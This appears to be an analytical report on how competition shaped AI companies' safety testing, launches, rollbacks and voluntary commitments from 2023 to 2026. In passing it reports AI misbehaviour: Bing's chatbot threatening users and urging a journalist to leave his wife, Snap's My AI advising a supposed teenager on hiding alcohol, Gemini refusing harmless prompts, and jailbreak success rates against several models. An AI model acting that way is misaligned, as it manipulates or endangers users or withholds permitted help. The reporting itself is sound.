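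A slide presentation that *The New York Times* reviewed in January 2023 described Google's new process, according to a report carried by Khaleej Times. Google set up a fast track called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check technology for fairness and ethics to approve AI projects more quickly. Teams developing AI would find ways to conduct their own reviews, and the company would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

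Google's slides listed accuracy, safety and the removal of misinformation as priorities for the search engine with a chatbot. For other products, Google set a lower bar and would try to curb hate, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". He promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models grew more powerful, though it had just released a chatbot to the public after 13 days' work.

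Bloomberg reported that Google scored products on their readiness in several categories, and that in December Gennai told her group some scores could be lower than before. Child safety still had to reach 100%. On fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she said that the company might not have time to get to 99% and that "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something". If the scale is roughly linear, the shortfall Google tolerated would have grown from 1 point to as many as 20. But she was describing in a meeting what might be enough, and Bard's actual score never became public.

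There is a strong case that ChatGPT caused Google's change. An executive had defended Google's cautious policy a month earlier, and in an internal memo obtained by CNBC, Google asked one AI team to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". Pichai has since given a similar explanation. In *Does Google even want to win at AI?*, he recalls feeling that "the Overton window", the range of things the public would accept, "had changed" because people were adopting the technology faster than Google had expected.

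Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company forced her out in 2020, doubted that the safety staff had lost much power, because she thought they had never had any. She told *The Washington Post* that Google had been slow because it lacked a business reason to risk its reputation, and that ChatGPT might have given it one. Her account agrees with the others about the cause but differs on how much there was to lose, since Google never had a firm safety norm to abandon if its earlier caution was mostly commercial.

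### The verdicts on Bard

Google asked employees to try Bard before it launched. One called it "a pathological liar", according to screenshots of the internal discussion. Another reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message that began "Bard is worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Many of them agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong on simple facts.

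In March, two reviewers in Gennai's group submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the process told *The New York Times* that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Gennai disputes that she played down the risks. She says she corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the list, then passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided to go ahead.

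She did not deny removing the recommendation. She said that because Bard was an experiment, Google's reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should launch. That restriction matters more than the argument over her edits, because reviewers have much less influence if they can list dangers but not recommend a delay.

### How good was Google's defence?

Google said that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates, with continued training, guardrails and disclaimers. Google did limit access at first, giving Bard only to trusted testers, as Bove (2023) reported in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*. About six weeks later it opened a waitlist, which lasted another 50 days. DALL-E 2 had been released in stages over about six months, while ChatGPT had no staged release, so Google lowered its own standard on access but was still more careful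 than OpenAI.

The "experiment" label is harder to defend. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive the shortcomings of anything they called an experiment. Such a warning helps a user who reads it and checks Bard's scuba diving advice against another source, but not people who come across Bard's false statements after someone has copied them to a website.

Fortune reported in April 2023 that a research group had got Bard to generate misinformation on 8 out of 10 topics "with the right prompts". The filters were therefore easy to get round, but the result does not show that ordinary users often saw such answers or that ChatGPT would have done better. Some Google employees believed that Bard was safer than its competitors, but Google had found in an analysis that OpenAI's tools were better than its own at identifying hateful, toxic, sexual and violent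 content.

Bard's first public mistake was a factual error in Google's own promotional material in February. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day, according to Tercek's *The AI Arms Race intensifies the bizarre dynamics*. Investors may have been reacting to the error itself, or they may just as well have concluded that Google was behind. Google still launched Bard six weeks later. Baidu's shares also fell on the day it presented Ernie Bot, reducing the company's value by about $3 billion, according to Fortune.

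### Pressure at Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's clearest statement about speed is an email that Sam Schillace, a technology executive, sent in March 2023, after the new Bing had launched. He wrote that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about problems the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, even if it is sometimes only weeks ahead. Reporters often place the email at the start of the race. Because it came after the launch, it shows how one executive thought during the rush but cannot explain the decision to release Bing.

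The same caution applies to Microsoft's ethics staff. The company began breaking up its Ethics and Society team in October 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and moved most members to other groups. The few who remained worked with the Bing team and recorded concerns that users might depend on the chatbot too much or mistake it for a person. Microsoft laid them off in mid-March 2023, and ChatGPT may have sped up that decision. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

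The evidence from Meta is weaker still. One employee told *The Washington Post* that colleagues were circulating memos to request faster approval of AI projects. Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental AI research, replied that the company always looked for efficient reviews but that its priority was "to make the right decisions". The memos are evidence of pressure from employees, but the report does not show that managers changed the approval process in response.

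### Bing's long conversations

Within days of the Bing launch, users posted conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, threatened them or insisted on obvious errors. The best-known exchange was with Roose, who talked to it for about two hours on 14 February. The chatbot told him its name was Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

On 17 February, ten days after launching its chatbot, Microsoft responded by limiting users to 5 exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so a long, strange conversation tends to make its later replies stranger, and starting a new one removes the earlier text. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or provoke replies in a tone Microsoft had not intended. *Google’s Cautious Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, which quotes Miles Kruppa and Sam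 Schechner of *The Wall Street Journal*, notes that these limits made Google's slower approach look potentially prudent.

The cap was crude but quick, and Microsoft raised it to 6 exchanges per conversation four days later and to 30 by early June. This was a reasonable emergency measure if the company had fixed the underlying behaviour in the meantime, but outsiders could judge that only by trying the product.

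Google seems to have learned from the episode. When it opened Bard to the public in March, six weeks after Bing's launch, it said it had capped the number of exchanges in a dialogue to keep conversations helpful and on topic. Bing had launched without such a cap, and the problem the cap addressed had made headlines by the time Bard opened.

### My AI and the teenage test accounts

Snapchat allows users as young as 13, so teenagers were bound to use its chatbot, My AI. In March 2023, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, told My AI that he was 15 and planning a birthday party, and it advised him on hiding the smell of alcohol and cannabis. Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry, posed as a 13-year-old girl about to travel with a 31-year-old man. The chatbot responded with encouragement when it should have recognised that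 a child was in danger.

Adults looking for failures ran only a handful of these tests, so the results don't show how often real teenagers received such replies. But the testers needed no clever tricks to get them. They stated an age, and My AI's replies did not account for what it implied.

Snap said in early April that My AI would now take account of the birth date on a user's account, though this helps only if the user gave a true one. It also promised parents more information about their children's use of the chatbot, and about two weeks later it began opening My AI to everyone. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, issued a preliminary enforcement notice that October because it thought Snap had not properly assessed the risks to children before launch. It closed the case in May 2024, more than a year after the launch, once Snap had carried out a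 more thorough assessment.

### Italy's order

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, went further than any other regulator that spring. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. The Garante objected that the company had not told people how it used their data and had no evident legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. ChatGPT also gave false information about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

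In April the authority set out what OpenAI had to do for the service to return:

- publish a notice explaining how it processed data, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT
- rely on consent or "legitimate interest", a ground in European privacy law that requires weighing a firm's needs against people's rights, as its basis for training
- let people object to the use of their data, and correct or erase false information about themselves
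- ask users their age at once, and submit a plan by the end of May for a system that would actually verify it
- run a public information campaign in Italy

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. OpenAI had added the notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a screen on which Italian users had to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent. Three days earlier, it had also given users everywhere a setting to turn off chat history and keep those conversations out of training. OpenAI did not attribute that setting to Italy, but given the timing, Italy likely had some influence.

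The order dealt with privacy and children's access. It did not require OpenAI to test ChatGPT for dangerous advice, and a teenager could get past the new age screen by clicking a button. But it showed that a regulator could take a hit product off a national market within four months of launch and get changes in four weeks. In June, Ireland's data protection regulator said that Google had not given it enough information about Bard's privacy protections. Google postponed Bard's European Union launch until July, by which time it had added more privacy controls.

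### Which changes lasted

AI companies did not return to their earlier reluctance to let the public use powerful chatbots. By mid-May 2023, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had all opened theirs without a waitlist in most of the countries they served. AI Now Institute, a policy research group, published the judgment that ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment", which is hard to dispute in Google's case. The change did not necessarily make people less safe, since wider use also exposed faults that a small group of testers would have missed.

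Some of the new safeguards lasted longer than others. Microsoft relaxed its conversation limits within months. Snap's use of age information and the privacy controls that followed Italy's order both came after outside pressure, and both stayed. In China, Baidu could not open Ernie Bot to the general public until the end of August, after new rules had taken effect and the government had approved it.

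Google has not published its later fairness scores or the length of its reviews, so it is unclear whether the Green Lane lowered its internal standards temporarily or permanently. The company later withdrew faulty features, and it made voluntary commitments in July 2023, but neither action shows whether it restored those standards. Pichai said in May 2023 that building AI responsibly was "the only race that really matters", according to Competition Policy International's *Google Says AI ‘Not A Race’ As Microsoft Launches Upgrades*.

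Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sees the company's years of caution as a mistake and has said that it "messed up" by underinvesting in AI, as Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* reported. In April 2026 he was urging its AI staff to move faster again, this time because of Anthropic. Cai (2026), in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, also notes that Google's Gemini model briefly overtook its competitors in November 2025. Google had started months behind and still reached the front three years later, so Schillace's belief that a few weeks might decide the long-term winner looks like a poor reason to have skipped any precautions.

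## Withdrawn features and written commitments, mid-2023 to 2024

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Google and Microsoft were among 16 companies that promised not to release an AI model if they couldn't keep its severe risks within limits. The week before, Google had put AI-written answers above its search results for everyone in the United States, and users soon found one that recommended glue as a pizza ingredient. The day before the summit, Microsoft had announced a feature that regularly takes pictures of a computer's screen. Both companies had to pull back these features within weeks, as Google had already done with an image generator in February.

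| Feature | Launch | First retreat | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images of people | 1 February 2024 | 22 February: Google pauses them after 21 days | Images from a newer model in late August, for paying users first |
| AI Overviews | 14 May 2024, for all US users | By 30 May: Google restricts them, within 16 days | Google never took the feature down |
| Recall | Planned for 18 June 2024 | 7 June: Microsoft turns it off by default. 13 June: Microsoft postpones it | An opt-in version with stronger encryption, for testers in November and generally in April 2025 |

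### Gemini's images of people

Google added image generation to Bard about a week before it renamed the chatbot Gemini. OpenAI had offered image generation in ChatGPT since the previous October, and VentureBeat described Google's update as a way to step up its competition with ChatGPT.

Users soon found that Gemini drew racially diverse Nazis and non-white Vikings. Google paused the feature on 22 February, as Morris (2024) reported that day in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. The fault lay in a safeguard, which Raghavan (2024) explained on Google's behalf in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone asked for a football player, for example, but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended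 and refused some harmless prompts. Google had also set up filters to prevent violent and sexual images and pictures of real people, but it hadn't tested its filters enough.

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company had "definitely messed up" and blamed it mostly on "not thorough testing", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*. Insiders told The Verge that the faulty responses got through testing because Google rushed the release, and that it used an older image model to launch sooner. Their account is anonymous and reported second-hand in Benzinga's *Google's Push To Hurry Up Was The Culprit Behind Gemini's Image Mess*, but it fits Brin's admission, which embarrassed his own company. Neither account names ChatGPT as the reason for the rush, but rivalry is the most likely explanation because OpenAI had released the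 same feature four months earlier.

The failure cost Alphabet $90 billion in market value, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff the images were "completely unacceptable". In early March, Brin said Gemini was already at least 80% better on the cases Google had tested. Google still kept images of people switched off until late August, which suggests it took more care over the repair than over the launch.

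### AI Overviews

AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, had a much longer trial. They began in May 2023 as an opt-in experiment, according to PPC Land. A year later, Google opened them to all US users. It expected them to reach hundreds of millions of people within a week and more than a billion by the end of the year, Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon* reported.

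*AI Overviews*, Google's post about the errors that followed the feature's launch, says the company had tested it extensively beforehand. Staff had tried to provoke bad answers, checked samples of typical searches and run the feature on a share of real traffic. But "How many rocks should I eat?" was not a typical search, and almost nobody had asked it before screenshots of the answer spread. There was very little serious writing on the question online, and the overview drew on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. The advice about glue came from a discussion forum.

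A year of staged release should have caught some of this. It may have failed because the volunteers were using Google to look things up, while many people in May 2024 were trying to make it look foolish. Google also said that some screenshots were faked, including some about smoking while pregnant.

Google made more than a dozen changes. It got better at detecting nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire and forum posts, and showed fewer overviews on health and on other subjects where they had not helped. It reported that overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. That figure covers harmful or obscene content, so a plainly wrong answer might not count.

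Rivalry explains only part of this launch. Google began the experiment two months after it opened Bard to the public, and ChatGPT is an obvious reason why it wanted AI answers in search. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026) describes the Google of two years earlier as desperate to catch up. But Google ran a year-long trial, which a panicking company would not do, and it unveiled both the experiment and the full release at its annual developer conference, whose date doesn't depend on OpenAI. Google was hasty in the last step, when it expanded from volunteers to an entire country. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* argues that when Google slows down or reverses course, it does so for its own benefit, not for the sake of the websites that depend on it.

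By November 2025, AI Overviews had 2 billion monthly users, according to Fortune (2025). Big Technology reported that Google had moved faster that year with fewer mistakes, and that insiders credited Pichai's tone after the failures of 2024. If they are right, Google's weak testing was temporary, but the insiders were praising their own employer, and a year without a viral embarrassment is a poor measure of how well a company tests.

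Google still withdraws features that annoy people. In August 2026 it ended a small trial of AI-generated pictures in recipe results after a recipe site complained, as Search Engine Land's *Google Search pauses AI-generated images within AI Overviews* reported.

### Recall

Recall periodically takes snapshots of a computer's screen so that the user can later search for anything that appeared there. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, presented it as a "photographic memory" for the company's AI assistant. Microsoft planned to ship it on 18 June 2024 with a new line of laptops called Copilot+ PCs. Privacy and security critics worried that a thief or an abusive partner might open Recall's searchable record of passwords, messages and bank statements.

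Microsoft backed down in two steps. On 7 June it announced that Recall would be off by default (Redmond Channel Partner, *Microsoft Reconsiders Controversial Windows Recall Feature*, 2024). People setting up a laptop would get a clear choice to turn it on or leave it off (Thurrott, *Microsoft Provides Update on Recall, Addresses Complaints*). Microsoft also added "just in time" decryption, which keeps the snapshots encrypted until the user proves their identity (Microsoft, *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*). Six days later it postponed the release, and the laptops shipped without their flagship feature (ABC News, *Microsoft delays controversial AI Recall feature on new Windows computers*). This was not strictly a rollback, because no customer had Recall yet.

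Volunteer testers got the new version of Recall on 22 November, according to Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). They had to opt in, and Microsoft removed the feature by default from computers that an employer or school manages, according to Petri's *Windows Recall and ‘Click to Do’ Preview Now Available on Copilot+ PCs*. Microsoft released it generally in April 2025, ten months later than planned.

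Of the three cases, Recall was the least influenced by a rival. There was no hit screen-recording product for Microsoft to copy, and it was trying to create one. The laptops' shipping date better explains the hurry. Microsoft had also published a post on 3 May calling security its top priority. It announced Recall 17 days later and then had to redesign it for security reasons.

### The White House commitments

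The first written safety promises that the main rivals shared date from July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made them to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments:

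- test new models with staff and outside experts, including for bias and for help with weapons or hacking
- share information about risks with other companies and governments
- protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-made audio and images
- publish each major model's abilities, limits and safety test results
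- do research on societal risks, and protect privacy and children
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

The July text left a large gap for companies catching up with the leaders. Promises that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and DALL-E 2, so they did not cover a model that matched GPT-4 without surpassing it. CNAS (2023), a security think tank, pointed out the wording within days. The September signers agreed to a stricter version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

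No one was responsible for checking whether companies kept their White House commitments. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called compliance patchy. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest assessment. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that the company's own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed it had met.

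| Company or group | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| Apple | 13% |
| Average of the seven July 2023 signers | 69% |
| Average of the eight September 2023 signers | 45% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |

Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off, so its score is a little unfair. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 got zero. They scored best on watermarking, averaging 92%, partly because Wang and colleagues gave full marks to firms that make no audio or images. The eight that do averaged 84%.

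A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish any. Points can also mislead. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, in part because they had built safety assessments into their pre-launch process, but Google earned it for a period that includes the Gemini image failure.

### The Seoul commitments

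The 16 companies that signed in Seoul were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The group was more international than the White House one and included a Chinese firm. Others joined later, bringing the total to 20.

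Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and describe what the company would do if a model reached one. In the extreme, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers only the most advanced general-purpose models. It often qualifies its commitments with "as appropriate", and it lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons.

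When the deadline arrived, The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the original signers, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise. Companies continued to publish policies after that. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with a published policy, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signers had none, including all three Chinese signers.

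The published frameworks commit companies to rather little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are to be expected on criteria from industries with decades of practice. But a company that adopted the best practice from any of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

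It is harder to find out whether companies follow their frameworks because a reviewer first has to turn phrases like "as appropriate" into something measurable, as *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) explains. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns.

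### Did the promises raise the floor?

The leading companies mostly committed to what they were already doing. OpenAI had spent months testing GPT-4 before it signed the White House commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, and OpenAI's statement that day cited its own framework as an example of what the commitments would promote. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July 2023 signers scored well because their business practices already fitted the promises, but they can't test this because nobody scored the companies before they signed.

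The Seoul summit probably did raise the norm for written rules on catastrophic risk among the other firms, though from no rules to fairly weak ones. Three companies had frameworks before the summit, and 12 had them by late 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline, and are unlikely to have all chosen that month without it.

The Seoul thresholds concern severe risks from frontier models, so they did not apply to consumer features such as Google's inaccurate images of Vikings, its search advice to put glue on pizza, or Microsoft's storage of screenshots in Recall. The White House commitments were more relevant. They probably covered Google's image model, which was newer than DALL-E 2, and so required Google to test it for bias. Google evidently did so, and overcorrected. But a promise to test does not settle how long the tests last or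 whether a bad result stops the launch. None of the eight commitments dealt with default settings, which were the main thing Microsoft had to change in Recall.

Harris (2024) gave the US Senate an example from social media of a company that held back alone. In 2018 Facebook cut back on viral videos, TikTok filled the gap, and Facebook and Instagram later brought back similar videos as "reels" to recover the lost users. A joint commitment could have prevented that only if it had covered viral videos. In 2024, Google and Microsoft competed on new features for ordinary users, and public ridicule, a falling share price and angry security experts restrained them far more in this area than any commitment they had signed.

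The commitments may matter more now that governments have built on them. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, and the European Union's code of practice for AI models also requires signatories to have a framework. These rules give the Seoul promise some force it lacked in 2024, but they also give companies a good reason to keep their frameworks vague.

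## DeepSeek, shorter testing and rules that depend on rivals, 2025 to 2026

On 27 January 2025, a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value that day. DeepSeek had not signed the White House or Seoul commitments.

Investors were reacting both to the app and to R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek had published a week earlier. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at a much lower price, and anyone could download it. This was a sign that OpenAI's technical lead had shrunk, so the app's effects are harder to attribute to its popularity than ChatGPT's were.

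### Which releases moved

OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote on X that a new competitor was "invigorating" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days after DeepSeek topped the chart, OpenAI released o3-mini and gave free users a reasoning model for the first time.

DeepSeek can't have shortened the outside safety testing of o3-mini, although the model's release looks like a rushed response to R1. On 17 January, before R1 came out, Altman said that outside safety researchers had already tested o3-mini and that it would ship in about two weeks. It shipped exactly two weeks later, with a system card. DeepSeek may have influenced the price, since Altman announced free access on 23 January, three days after R1's release.

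Deep research, an OpenAI agent that browses the web and writes reports, is more likely to have been rushed. OpenAI launched it on 2 February for subscribers paying $200 a month and published its system card 23 days later, as it extended access to cheaper plans. OpenAI may have brought the launch forward, but an ordinary staged release could also explain the delay in publishing the card.

Chinese rivals moved quickly too. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max on 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday, and Baidu made its Ernie Bot free from April. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, began offering R1 on its Azure cloud service nine days after DeepSeek published it. Microsoft said it had red-teamed the model first, which must have taken nine days or less.

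### How safe R1 was

Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried to get R1 to answer 50 harmful prompts, chosen at random from a standard set, using an automated method of getting round refusals. Cisco's *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* (2025) compares the results with those for five American models:

| Model | Harmful prompts that succeeded |
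|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 96% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 86% |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 26% |

R1 did worst, but only by two prompts, with Llama second worst. If there was a shared baseline for resisting this kind of attack, several American companies weren't meeting it either.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a later version of R1 that September. When testers used a common jailbreaking method, the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The US government treats DeepSeek as a strategic rival, but the gap is too large to attribute to bias. The two tests used different methods, so they can't show a trend, but neither supports the idea that American firms loosened their refusals to match DeepSeek's.

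### Governments respond

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The order came three days after the app reached the top of the American chart, whereas the authority had taken four months to act against ChatGPT.

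DeepSeek made more concessions in South Korea, where it suspended new downloads in February and resumed them in late April after revising its privacy policy. Australia, Taiwan and Texas barred the app from government devices, mainly because they feared that data would reach the Chinese state.

None of these measures addressed how readily R1 gave harmful answers, and regulators couldn't recall the model because people had already downloaded copies. By 2025, partly because of ChatGPT, regulators had a quick procedure for privacy problems, but they had nothing comparable for a model that answered every harmful prompt in a test.

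### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models. Testers had been given six months for GPT-4, and one said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing. The newspaper's sources, mostly anonymous, blamed competition for the shorter testing.

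METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave some on-the-record support for claims of shorter testing. It wrote that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple software tools around the model. This is one outside tester's experience, so it doesn't show how long OpenAI's own staff had to test the model.

OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Decoder noted that a revised safety framework followed shortly after the reports.

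That framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), supports parts of both accounts. OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning produced new abilities with less training, so it could release better models more often and needed tests suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment". Every covered model goes through automated tests. If OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence, it may request "deep dives", which involve slower work such as red-teaming by human experts or laboratory studies.

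A few days of automated tests might find as much as several weeks of manual ones, but they can't replace an expert spending two months getting to know a model. The cut in testing was probably real, and some of it probably weakened the review. It's much less clear that any hit product was to blame. OpenAI was releasing several models a year in competition with Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, and most of them were upgrades to a chatbot that was already the world's most popular.

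### Late and missing system cards

Safety documents slipped as well, and here the dates are public.

| Model | Release | Safety document | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April, 22 days later | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No separate system card | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Late August, about six weeks later | None at launch |

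Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro internally and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. But Google opened the "experimental" version to free users within a week. It had used the label in a similar way for Bard two years earlier. Google later published a six-page card, which Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology saw as part of a race to the bottom on transparency. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google said it was meeting its public commitments.

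OpenAI's explanation is more reasonable, since GPT-4.1 was less capable overall than models OpenAI had already documented. xAI had the weakest case. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it for launching Grok 4 without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, in which case publishing the results would have taken little effort.

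When a company publishes a model card late, outsiders lose the chance to object before millions of people are using the model, though the testing itself may have been done on time. Google had a reason to hurry that had little to do with a rival's app, because Gemini 2.5 Pro led several capability rankings when it came out. The lapse was also partly reversible, because a three-week delay like Google's could now break California's transparency law.

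### OpenAI's clause on rivals

The revised framework contains a section on what OpenAI might do if another developer creates or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability in an area that OpenAI tracks, without comparable safeguards. A High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, such as by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and a Critical model opens a new route. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

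If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it:

- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back that up

The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the danger one company adds to what already exists. If an attacker can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI's filter inconveniences legitimate users and prevents little harm. Suppose a rival's filter stops 40% of dangerous requests about viruses and OpenAI's stops 95%. OpenAI could in principle drop to 50% if it judged that the overall risk would barely change.

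That judgement is the weak point. OpenAI makes it alone, with advice from its advisory group and oversight from a board committee. The clause also does not mention popularity, although a lax product adds more danger if it is a hit than if nobody uses it. OpenAI has far more users than most rivals, and a dangerous answer is easier to find in an app people already have than in an obscure model.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The fear of an endless downward spiral in safety standards is a little overstated. Two companies that honestly followed the rule couldn't keep undercutting each other, because each would have to keep its standards above the other's. The likelier problem is that a third company with no such rule could lead everyone else to lower their standards.

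OpenAI also considers competitors in its ordinary reviews, under a provision that could matter more than the better-known one. When its advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other firms' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much weight the group gave that risk.

DeepSeek was a popular rival with weak safeguards, but R1 would not have triggered the clause by OpenAI's standards. R1 was roughly level with o1, and in April 2025 OpenAI considered even its most advanced models incapable of severe harm in the areas it tracked.

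DeepSeek did change OpenAI's approach to openness. Altman said in late January that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing models for download, and OpenAI published its gpt-oss models that August. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. The resulting model stayed below the High threshold and added little to the biological abilities of existing open models, including DeepSeek's. This was marginal-risk reasoning too, but OpenAI supported it with published tests and had delayed the release for more safety testing.

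### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic went further than its rivals by promising to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the promise covered both development and deployment. Anthropic replaced the promise on 24 February 2026.

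Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what other firms do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the firms with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

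Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory study was also inconclusive, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. The company added that US federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety rules, and that a single company might be unable to provide some of the protections future models could need. The research organisation RAND had described the strictest of its security levels for model weights as "currently not possible".

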